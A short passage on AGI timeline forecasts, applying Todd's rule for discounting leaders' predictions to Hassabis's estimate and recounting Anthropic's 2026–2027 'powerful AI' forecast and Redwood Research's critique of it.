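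A prediction can miss its date and still be closer to the truth than a cautious one. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen months. Applying the same multiplier to Hassabis's two to three years gives two to nine years, or roughly 2028 to 2035. This range is only a rough guide, because Todd based the rule on short-term predictions about particular abilities, not on predictions about AGI.

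Anthropic's best-known forecast is close to its deadline. In 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI", which it defined partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had defined its terms more precisely and predicted some earlier milestones, so that people could check progress before the deadline.
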